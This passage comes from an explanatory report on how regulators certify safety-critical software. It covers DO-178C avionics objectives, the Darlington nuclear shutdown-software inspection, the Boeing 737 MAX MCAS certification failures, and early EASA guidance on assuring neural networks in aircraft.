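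The reviewers of that requirement had to check that it complied with the system requirement. They might have spotted the assumption, but they would have needed to know about wet runways as well as software. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of aircraft software that correctly implemented a dangerous requirement.

Holloway and Graydon conclude that DO-178C relies on other people to supply good system requirements and a sound safety assessment. If those are right, correct software is also safe. They think some critics have missed this because the standard's wording tends to obscure it. They also found that no objective directly requires developers to show that their high-level or low-level requirements are complete. A reviewer can trace every listed requirement without noticing that one is missing.

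Traceability also lets people approve a program that no single person understands. The reviewer of the spoiler code needs to understand only one low-level requirement and one line of code. Somebody else compares that requirement with the one above it. This is probably the only practical way to check a very large program, but reviewers who each see one part can miss problems that involve several functions at once. Holloway and Graydon doubted whether safety assessment and software development could remain separate as aircraft systems became more interconnected.

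The regulator may understand even less, because the FAA can choose not to take part in the liaison that DO-178C describes. Developers must still submit certain documents and make their evidence available to the FAA on request, but if the FAA doesn't take part, they can treat the liaison objectives as met once they have produced the documents. Bank supervisors were in a similar position, since they mostly examined how a bank reviewed its models and left the bank to examine the models themselves.

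### Whether the process makes software safer

Littlewood and Strigini gave a critical summary of DO-178's approach in 1993. They wrote that regulators need a very low probability of failure, but because nobody can prove that a system achieves it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". In 2011 they acknowledged that some people had called this a caricature, but they still saw little hard evidence that the practices recommended in safety standards generally improve the chances of success. For example, formal methods had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

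Holloway and Graydon's work supports part of this criticism, although they did not set out to attack the standard. When they tried to write down why meeting the objectives should make software acceptable, they often found no stated reason in DO-178C or its supporting documents. The committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each objective should apply to. Holloway and Graydon suspect this helps explain why manufacturers report being treated differently by different assessors. An assessor who doesn't know what an objective is for will find it hard to judge whether unusual evidence satisfies it.

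Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, made a narrower complaint in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. Engineers can measure the reliability of only some software, so standards are unlikely to require measurement. A developer who does only what the standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Defenders of DO-178 use the critics' own calculations to argue that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, regulators were right not to ask for it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a failure rate from every developer, but it doesn't show that DO-178's objectives work.

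A better defence is that careful development is evidence that the software has no dangerous faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. Software without such faults will never cause a disaster, however long it flies. If engineers could justify 99% confidence that a program had no dangerous faults, the chance of it causing a disaster over the life of the fleet would be at most 1%, compared with 9% for a system that only just met the one-in-a-billion target. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice provides evidence of this kind and think standards should recognise it explicitly.

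The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n. That person should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row, all on similar projects, and each success would be hard to confirm.

The other obvious defence of DO-178 is airliners' good safety record. The record is real evidence that the whole system of design, certification, training and maintenance works, but much weaker evidence for any single part of it. DO-178 has been the usual route to approval for decades, so there is no comparable fleet whose software was developed without it.

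The process finds faults, and removing them presumably makes aircraft safer. But researchers have not established how much each of the 71 objectives adds to safety, so a regulator who wanted to drop some, or copy a few for another industry, would have to choose largely on engineering judgement.

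## The Darlington reactor software that had to be understood before it was licensed

In 1989, Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), held up the new Darlington power station because it could not tell whether the station's safety software was correct. Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company, was building four reactors at the site, east of Toronto. Before granting a licence, the AECB wanted people to work out exactly what the software did and compare this with what it was meant to do.

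Each reactor has two emergency shutdown systems. The first drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the second injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In each system, three computers read separate sensors, and the reactor shuts down if any two computers detect danger. Earlier Canadian reactors used relays and analogue circuits instead. Ontario Hydro expected software to be cheaper and easier to change, and predicted it would save about C$1 million.

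For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on all sides of the dispute that followed. The AECB paid for Craigen's part in the survey, but the longest interview was with engineers from Ontario Hydro and from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which developed the software.

### An audit that found no major faults

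In 1982 the AECB had no objection in principle to computerised shutdown, but asked the company to keep the system as simple as past designs. There was no detailed code of practice for such software. In 1985 the AECB's auditors found that the developers had sometimes departed from their own plan and had started coding before the specification came out. By the end of 1986, AECB staff were struggling to review the documents. They were convinced there was a serious problem but did not know exactly what it was.

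The AECB had far fewer staff than the companies it regulated, so it usually checked their working methods and left them to check the product. An audit of this kind in June 1987 found no major faults. By September, David Parnas, a computer scientist the AECB had hired mid-year, had reviewed the software itself and judged it inadequate for safety-critical use.

He complained mainly that nobody could review the software properly, so nobody could know whether it was good enough. He wanted Ontario Hydro to restructure it using "information hiding", which means dividing a program into parts that don't depend on each other's internal details, so that a reviewer can check one part without reading the others. The company refused because it had modelled the software on a proven hardware system at another of its stations, testing had revealed no safety problems, and a rewrite might introduce new errors.

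Few outsiders accepted this argument, though it was a respectable one. Another prominent computer scientist, Harlan Mills, confirmed Parnas's findings. Nuclear software experts in four other countries told the AECB there might be a serious problem. In November 1988, Ontario Hydro's internal review concluded that the software did not meet its original design standards. The company then hired Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist. She thought people could review the code but recommended changes to it, and the AECB considered her findings broadly similar to its own.

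In January 1989, Parnas proposed that Ontario Hydro could keep its code if it showed, through a systematic inspection, that the code matched the requirements and did nothing else. Kelly, a retired engineer who worked on the inspection, recalls in his talk *Parnas Tables* that the company agreed "reluctantly". He estimates that the company was paying about $1.8 million a day in interest on the money it had borrowed to build the station.

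### Three teams and their tables

The inspectors first needed a precise statement of what the software should do. *Software Inspections We Can Trust* (Parnas, 2002) gives an example of the kind of English sentence they had to replace. The sentence requires the software to shut off some pumps if the water level is above 100 metres for four seconds. Suppose that four readings, taken a second apart, are 103, 103, 99 and 103 metres. The pumps should stop if "water level" means the average reading, which is 102, but keep running if it means the lowest, which is 99. Parnas considers the second interpretation the most literal and also "a disaster waiting to happen", presumably because one brief dip would keep the pumps on.

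Three teams shared the work. One, led by AECL's Dominic Chan, rewrote the requirements as tables. Another, led by Ontario Hydro's Rick Hohendorf, worked from the code and wrote tables of what each routine did to each variable. A third, led by Glenn Archinoff, also of Ontario Hydro, tried to prove that the two sets of tables agreed. Auditors then checked the proofs.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the software must signal a shutdown, or trip, when the coolant gets too hot:

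| Coolant temperature | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| 310°C or more | On |
| Between 305°C and 310°C | Unchanged |
| 305°C or less | Off |

The middle row is a dead band. Without it, the signal would flicker on and off whenever the temperature hovered around 310°C. A table like this must be complete, meaning that every possible temperature falls in some row, and disjoint, meaning that no temperature falls in more than one (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012, *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*).

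Now suppose the programmer wrote these two lines:

`if T > 310 then Trip := true;`
`if T < 310 then Trip := false;`

The second team would read the code without assuming that it was right, and write down its effect in each case. The third team would then split the temperatures wherever either table changes and compare the results:

| Coolant temperature | Required | What the code does | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
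| Above 310°C | On | On | Yes |
| Exactly 310°C | On | Unchanged | No |
| Between 305°C and 310°C | Unchanged | Off | No |
| 305°C or less | Off | Off | Yes |

The code has two faults. If the coolant warms to exactly 310°C and stays there, the signal never turns on. If the coolant reaches 312°C and then cools to 308°C, the signal turns off too early, because the programmer typed 310 instead of 305 in the second line, which removed the dead band.

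Ordinary testing could easily miss both. A tester who started with the signal off and tried 300°C, 308°C and 312°C in that order would get the correct results of off, off and on. Those three tests would also run every line and exercise both outcomes of each of the two decisions, which would satisfy even the coverage rule for the most critical avionics software.

The tables also made it harder for reviewers to approve code they had not understood. Parnas observes that in a conventional review it is easier to say "OK" than to look for subtle errors, and people can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet. At Darlington, a reviewer had to write down what the code did, and someone else then checked it. Hohendorf disliked some of the rules, but he valued the exercise because, in his experience, no one outside the development group would otherwise examine the code closely.

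The regulator had to understand the tables too. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the companies' work for the AECB, needed a month or two to learn the notation. He ended up writing many of the proofs himself and asking questions whenever his results differed from Ontario Hydro's. US bank supervisors and the FAA don't have to check work that closely.

### What the inspection cost and found

Most sources give a total of about 26,000 lines for the two programs, but many of those lines were comments. Craigen and colleagues asked for a count without comments, which came to 2,547 executable lines for the first shutdown system. The paperwork for each system still filled 25 three-inch binders. Kelly shows a routine of 34 executable lines that averages the readings from groups of detectors, and says its tables would run to about 21 pages.

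Inspection of the first system began in August 1989 and led to a low-power licence in November. The teams finished inspecting the second system in February 1990, and the AECB licensed operation at full power. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the work took 35 person-years, with as many as 25 to 30 people involved at one point. The inspectors had almost no specialised tools and made many of the tables in Excel. Alan Wassyng, a consultant hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. Parnas had advised that inspectors need quiet time to think and should take evenings and weekends off, but Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

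Estimates of the cost vary widely. Craigen and colleagues put the shutdown computers at about C$16 million, including hardware, and attribute a quarter of that, C$4 million, to verification. Kelly arrives at $18 million by assuming 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, and elsewhere says more than $30 million was spent. The C$4 million figure, from 1993, is probably more reliable because it dates from soon after the work and fits the 35 person-years, but it may leave out some overtime and overheads.

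The delay cost far more on any of these estimates. Craigen and colleagues report that the software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps by as much as a year, while interest cost C$20 million a month. The interest therefore came to at least C$40 million, compared with an expected saving of C$1 million on hardware. Problems with vibration and bearings also contributed to Darlington's lateness.

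*Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (Parnas, 2005) reports that the inspectors found 218 discrepancies at a nuclear plant, apparently Darlington, after six years of careful testing. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that one was a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguity in the documentation had caused it. Ontario Hydro changed the code only where a discrepancy raised a safety concern, which Craigen and colleagues say happened in a few instances.

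### Whether it bought enough safety

Kelly concludes that the money produced "no increase in safety". He thinks the inspectors focused too much on whether the code met its requirements and too little on whether the system met its objectives. They also neglected the compiler, timing and the small operating-system kernel that the second shutdown system relied on. Chan thought that rewriting the requirements had made them clearer at a reasonable cost, but that the proofs did little except convince the AECB. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that they had already reached an adequate standard without the proofs.

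Their strongest evidence is probably Leveson's separate study of the code. She used fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome, such as a failure to trip, and works backwards to find what could cause it. The analysis found no error that could have led to such an outcome, but it prompted 42 changes, and she said Ontario Hydro felt safer as a result. Starting from the dangers may have been a better way to reduce danger than accounting for every line.

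Parnas replies that the inspection found serious errors in programs that people had tested for years, and that only one more error was found in the next 15 years of use and change. That record is encouraging, but the period includes a redesign, and a shutdown system rarely has to respond to a real emergency.

Kelly's "no increase" seems too strong if the inspection led to even a few safety-related corrections. But most of the 218 discrepancies evidently posed no danger, and nobody has estimated how much the corrections reduced the risk of an accident. The inspection also gave the AECB a reason to believe that the rest of the code was sound. A count of faults doesn't measure that benefit, and neither the developers' assurances nor a clean test record could have provided it.

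Parnas thought that restructuring the code before verifying it would have saved effort, although Leveson sided with Ontario Hydro, which disagreed. Lawford and Wassyng argue that any formal method would have been difficult to apply to software written without verification in mind. The AECB also deserves some of the blame for the extra effort, because it approved the idea of computerised shutdown before anyone had agreed on a standard for the software. The companies reasonably complained that the rules had changed while they were building.

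### A licence with a demand to redesign

In its letter of 23 February 1990, the AECB called the software acceptable for the time being but "unsuitable in the longer term". It asked Ontario Hydro to propose, by the end of April, a programme for defining a standard and then redesigning the software. Taylor explained that the AECB considered the software safe to run in the short term but impossible to maintain, because every later change would mean untangling the same code again. Kelly lists this under "not-so-good news", since Ontario Hydro had just spent millions proving that the software was correct.

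The AECB was in effect asking for a system that people could understand without another year of reconstruction. In the 1990s Ontario Hydro's engineers wrote the tables before the code. Lawford and Wassyng say the first shutdown system's new design had 60 modules and about 40,000 lines, including comments. A program called PVS checked the proofs for roughly 70% of more than 200 blocks of the design, and people wrote arguments for the rest by hand. After any change, the engineers could rerun the automated proofs overnight to see which ones failed.

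They also repeated all of the tools' work by hand, because a regulator gives little credit to a tool whose mistakes might go unnoticed. The AECB agreed to the process in principle and then checked only samples of the results. It could go back to sampling because an outsider could now follow the builder's work.

Lawford and Wassyng say the regulator did not force the engineers to write mathematical requirements this time. That suggests the engineers had come to find the tables useful, whatever they thought of the original inspection. But Craigen and colleagues found that some managers had become wary of replacing hardware with software at all, because they could not predict what licensing would cost.

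### Sizewell B and the code inside the chips

Britain faced a similar problem with Sizewell B, its first reactor with a software-based protection system. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister saying in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to using this software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

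As at Darlington, much of the checking came after the code was written. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection* (Ward, 1993) describes how analysts used MALPAS, a tool that examines a program mathematically without running it. Ward also cites a paper by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on showing that the source code was equivalent to the finished program stored in the memory chips.

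This addresses one of Kelly's complaints. In the coolant example, a compiler might translate "greater than 310" as "less than 310". Both teams' tables would still be correct, since neither team looked at the compiled program, but the reactor would be unprotected. DO-178C requires a comparable check for the most critical flight software.

Sizewell B also had a backup that did not depend on anyone understanding the software. According to Hansard (1989), the computerised protection system would cover all faults, and a secondary system without computers would cover the more likely ones. At Darlington, both shutdown systems ran on software. They used different hardware and programming languages, but separately written programs can still contain the same mistakes.

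### Small enough to read

People could inspect the Darlington software because it did very little. About 20 times a second in the first system, it read its sensors, compared the readings with limits and tripped the reactor if necessary. At Kelly's rate of 21 pages for 34 lines, tables for a program of a million executable lines would fill about 620,000 pages. His sample was fairly complex code, so the total might be lower, but no team could read even a tenth as many pages with the same care.

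The AECB's most useful request was therefore its original one, to keep the system as simple as past designs, and it should have enforced that request earlier. By the time it insisted on software that people could review, the code already existed and interest charges were mounting. The AECB still got its way because Ontario Hydro could not run the reactors without a licence. The company considered going back to hardware, but the specialised parts would have taken a year to arrive.

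## The Boeing 737 MAX and approved software its certifiers did not fully understand

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, false readings from one sensor led a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

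The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017. At Darlington, the regulator withheld a licence because its staff could not understand the software. The FAA's staff raised no such objection to MCAS, mainly because they never knew everything it did.

The most detailed technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The reviewers had about five months and could not see everything. Democratic congressional staff spent 18 months on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which puts more of the blame on commercial pressure and concealment. Together, the inquiries describe a wrong assumption about pilots, a change that nobody reassessed as a whole, and information that Boeing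 withheld or lost.

### How MCAS worked and how it grew

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, and at high angles of attack they help lift the nose. Without MCAS, the control column would have felt too light as the pilot approached a stall, which the regulations don't allow. MCAS restored the normal feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

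Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly but which certification requires. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to cover that. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. A slow approach to a stall doesn't produce the strong g-forces of a tight turn, so Boeing dropped high g-force as a condition for activation.

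| | Early version | Certified version |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acted | High speed | High and low speed |
| What activated it | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Furthest movement in one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. With the g-force condition gone, one faulty sensor could activate MCAS by itself.

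MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that pilots would move the stabiliser all the way back each time. Suppose instead that a pilot who is busy with other alarms removes only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees:

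| | Distance from the starting position |
|---|---|
| First activation | 2.5° |
| Pilot's correction | 1.0° |
| Second activation | 3.5° |
| Pilot's correction | 2.0° |
| Third activation | 4.5° |

Something like this happened on the Lion Air flight, where MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections.

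### A wrong assumption about pilots

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before they respond to a simulated fault, commonly one second to recognise it and three to react. Manufacturers had come to treat this delay as a prediction of how airline pilots would respond. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

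The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no study that supported the four seconds. The three-second part goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so nobody had to justify the standard figure.

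The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and described the result as catastrophic. In that time, MCAS as later certified would have moved the stabilizer its full 2.5 degrees.

A real sensor failure would also be more confusing than the one Boeing assessed. A false angle-of-attack reading can set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and can corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. Boeing did not adequately consider how these effects might distract pilots from the moving stabiliser. It also expected MAX pilots to have flown earlier 737s, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had come straight to the MAX.

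The assumption mattered because Boeing relied on pilots as the main protection against a false activation before it had tried to remove the danger or add a warning. This violated its own instructions for safe design.

The probability calculation was also lenient. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous" in part of the aircraft's range of flight conditions, so it had to show that this would happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the range. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours would therefore have passed. The reviewers thought the FAA had meant the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

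### A change that nobody reassessed as a whole

Boeing revised its requirements document for MCAS several times. Revision C covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment.

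Boeing also analyzed how single and combined faults would affect the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the case where one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

Analysing the worst case can hide a more likely danger. If each of the two sensors failed independently once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure), both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A regulator could accept that risk even if the double failure would kill everyone on board. But with MCAS, one failed sensor could cause a crash, and one of the two would fail about once in 50,000 hours.

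The certification rules made this easier to miss. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as a variant of it, so Boeing had to reassess only what it changed and what those changes affected. The sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, and nobody had to check what now depended on them. The old assumptions about how crews would respond to a faulty sensor also carried over, although MCAS had made them wrong.

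Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a function with the same name. The tanker's version worked differently, and the reviewers thought Boeing should have pointed this out to the FAA. Boeing never selected MCAS for extra study of how pilots would cope with it.

Each of these decisions concerned one part of the system. Someone needed to trace how a single false sensor reading would affect the software and then a startled pilot, but nobody had that job in the certification process.

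### What reached the FAA

Boeing told some FAA staff about MCAS, but in fragments and to groups that had little contact with each other. The certification documents did not make clear which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser, and some omitted its extension to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

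The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal study of this new use of the stabiliser. Such a study would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

Some of the missing information was scattered, but the House committee found that Boeing had withheld some of it. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

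The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, as US law allows. These employees act for the FAA but are paid by Boeing. (AI auditors who depend on the company they audit raise a similar problem.) About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme.

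The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and more later. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too.

Under Boeing's procedures, delegated employees had to try to settle a problem internally before consulting the FAA, and had to submit a summary of any technical conversation they had with the agency. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on these employees. The House committee found that several of them knew about the ten-second simulator test and did not report it, and that one had asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. JPMorgan's reviewers had likewise found a serious fault and then approved the model.

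Regulators around the world delegate certification work, and the reviewers did not object to this in principle. Delegation gives a regulator access to expertise it could not hire. But a regulator needs to understand enough to decide what it can safely delegate, and the FAA delegated review of the MCAS documents before it knew why they mattered. With two technical staff per programme, the FAA would have struggled even if Boeing had been completely open.

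### What pilots were told

Boeing removed the description of MCAS from its draft flight crew manual in early 2016, at about the time of Revision D, with no formal process to make sure that specialists in certification, operations and human factors agreed. Most pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it. The FAA raised the concern that many small changes might together require more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering the changes together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016.

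The FAA board that decided on training did not know enough about MCAS to notice what information it lacked. In text messages from later that year, a Boeing pilot described MCAS as "running rampant" in a simulator, The Phnom Penh Post reported. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators. The pilot who wrote the messages stood trial for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS either.

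That case shows how hard it is to tell whether information was withheld or lost. Penalties can deter people from hiding what they know, but they are much less useful when a company's own expert on the pilots' manual may not have known how the system worked.

### Whether the software met its requirements

On both flights, a sensor reported a high angle of attack and MCAS moved the stabiliser as its designers intended. The software carried out its requirements, which were dangerous, and neither inquiry blamed a coding error. Indonesia's investigators concluded that relying on one sensor had met all certification requirements, according to the extracts in World of Aviation.

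Tracing each requirement to code and tests would therefore have confirmed that MCAS met its written requirements, but could not have revealed that a requirement to compare the two sensors was missing or that pilots need more than four seconds to respond.

Broader tracing might still have caught the change. The low-speed figures in Revision D were a new requirement, and linking each requirement to its safety analysis would have shown that the analysis was out of date. But Boeing kept its assumptions on "coordination sheets" outside its requirements database. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that not all requirements were traceable, and that some notes in the database read like requirements although nobody had marked them for checking.

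A different piece of software on the MAX did fail to meet its requirements. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software had tied it to an optional gauge that many airlines had not bought, so it did not work on most aircraft. Traceability should catch this kind of fault. Boeing's engineers discovered it in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, and the company planned to fix it in 2020. The alert did not work on the Lion Air aircraft, where it might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor.

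### Training, maintenance and the crews

Boeing's defenders pointed out that software was only partly to blame for the Lion Air crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the plane's sensor, and that the FAA revoked the company's certificate on the day Indonesia published its final report. Investigators could not establish that the airline's mechanics had tested the sensor properly after installing it.

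The same aircraft had nearly the same problem on its previous flight. That crew, helped by an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. However, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) records that they left important details out of the aircraft's log. As a result, neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the problem had been.

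The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, in the order of events rather than of importance. Five concerned the design, its certification, the missing alert or the missing guidance for pilots. Three concerned the repair, the installation and the log. One concerned how the crew handled the emergency, including weaknesses that instructors had already noticed in training. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, interprets the report to mean that Boeing was the catalyst for the disaster but that the other factors were also necessary. The investigators' chairman was blunter, saying that "everything points back to the manufacturer" and to how MCAS was approved.

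By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered new instructions for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying very fast. With the electric trim off, pilots must turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, which takes more force at higher speeds. Standard MAX training did not specifically cover this. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. US and French investigators agreed about its role but objected that the report contained too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust.

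Better maintenance or flying could probably have prevented either crash. This is weak evidence that MCAS was acceptable, because a safety assessment for thousands of aircraft has to allow for bad repairs and struggling crews. The House committee found that, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an unmodified fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

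### The 2020 law and its state in 2026

Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and can't overpower the pilots. The FAA approved it in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses how the FAA had approved the original MCAS.

The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with these employees or stop them from talking to the FAA. The Act also calls for safety assessments that use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

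The most important change is that the FAA may not delegate a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment for an airliner until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. This is an understanding requirement for the regulator, limited to the subject that the FAA had understood least. It seems more practical than asking FAA engineers to understand every line of code, and it would have covered the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

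The Act has taken years to put into practice. The FAA issued its new rule on safety assessments in 2024. The same year, an expert panel created by the Act reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff. The panel also found that employees acting for the FAA had better protection than before but could still face retaliation.

The FAA certified the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, in August 2026. It said its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). In October it certified the largest version, the MAX 10, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10 was the first commercial aircraft to go through the Act's full requirements.

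One of the Act's requirements would have barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, which neither model had. Congress lifted the ban in exchange for two improvements across the whole MAX fleet. One lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The other is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other flight data. When two sensors disagree, this third estimate can usually show which is wrong. Newly built aircraft must have both improvements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

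Boeing has also regained some of its delegated authority. From September 2025, the company and the FAA alternated weeks doing the final checks that clear each new MAX and 787 for delivery, with similar findings. This was a good way to test whether the FAA could trust its delegates. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing do the checks itself (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). But these checks establish that an aircraft matches its approved design, and both MAXs that crashed had been built to a design the FAA had approved.

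## Certifying neural networks for aircraft

Aviation regulators are preparing to accept neural networks in aircraft, although nobody can fully explain how a large one reaches its answers. A neural network turns inputs into outputs by multiplying and adding numbers called weights, often millions of them. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples.

Manufacturers want to use neural networks for tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as recognising a runway in poor visibility, and for calculations that a network can do with less computing power than ordinary software. In both cases, the usual checks on flight software provide very little evidence about whether the network is safe.

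### Why the usual checks don't work

An invented network, far smaller than any real one, shows the problem. It recommends a cruising altitude from two inputs, m and t. m is how far the aircraft's mass exceeds 60 tonnes, in tens of tonnes, and t is how far the air temperature exceeds standard, in tens of degrees.

- a = max(0, 1.3m + 0.4t)
- b = max(0, 0.7m − 0.9t + 1)
- altitude in thousands of feet = 39 − 2.1a − 0.6b

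For a 70-tonne aircraft in air 10°C warmer than standard, m and t are both 1. Then a = 1.7 and b = 0.8, so the network outputs 34.95, a recommended altitude of about 35,000 feet.

This network has a high-level requirement, perhaps to recommend the altitude that burns the least fuel. But it has no low-level requirement, of the kind DO-178C expects, that explains why one of its weights is 0.4. Training produced 0.4 because that value, combined with the other seven numbers, fitted the examples. The developers could write "this weight shall be 0.4" afterwards, but that would record the result of training without giving a reason for it.

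Structural coverage fails too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises the whole network. The single calculation above ran all three lines and used all eight numbers. If 0.4 were wrongly 0.9, the same test would still give full coverage, but the recommendation would be 1,050 feet lower.

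Test coverage can expose a hidden maintenance mode in ordinary software because the mode has its own code, which the tests leave unexecuted. In a neural network, the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour, so there is no unexercised part for a reviewer to find. Cofer (2023), of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, adds that coverage of a network also can't reveal missing requirements or insufficient training data.

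The code that multiplies a neural network's inputs by its weights is short and conventional, and DO-178C still works on it, but DO-178C can't show whether the weights are any good. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the committee working on a new standard, explains that existing standards assume people design software for other people to read and audit. In a neural network, however, a machine produces the lowest level of the design.

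### Learning assurance

EASA decided to write guidance before approving anything. It published a roadmap for AI in 2020, a second version in 2023, and a series of concept papers on what manufacturers should expect. In place of code-level assurance, it uses "learning assurance", which its March 2024 concept paper defines as planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must perform as required, work on data it has not seen (generalisation) and stay reliable when conditions vary (robustness).

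Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, with requirements descending one arm and tests climbing the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, the work might go like this:

1. The developers define the conditions the system must handle, such as paved runways, daylight and at least five kilometres of visibility. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain.
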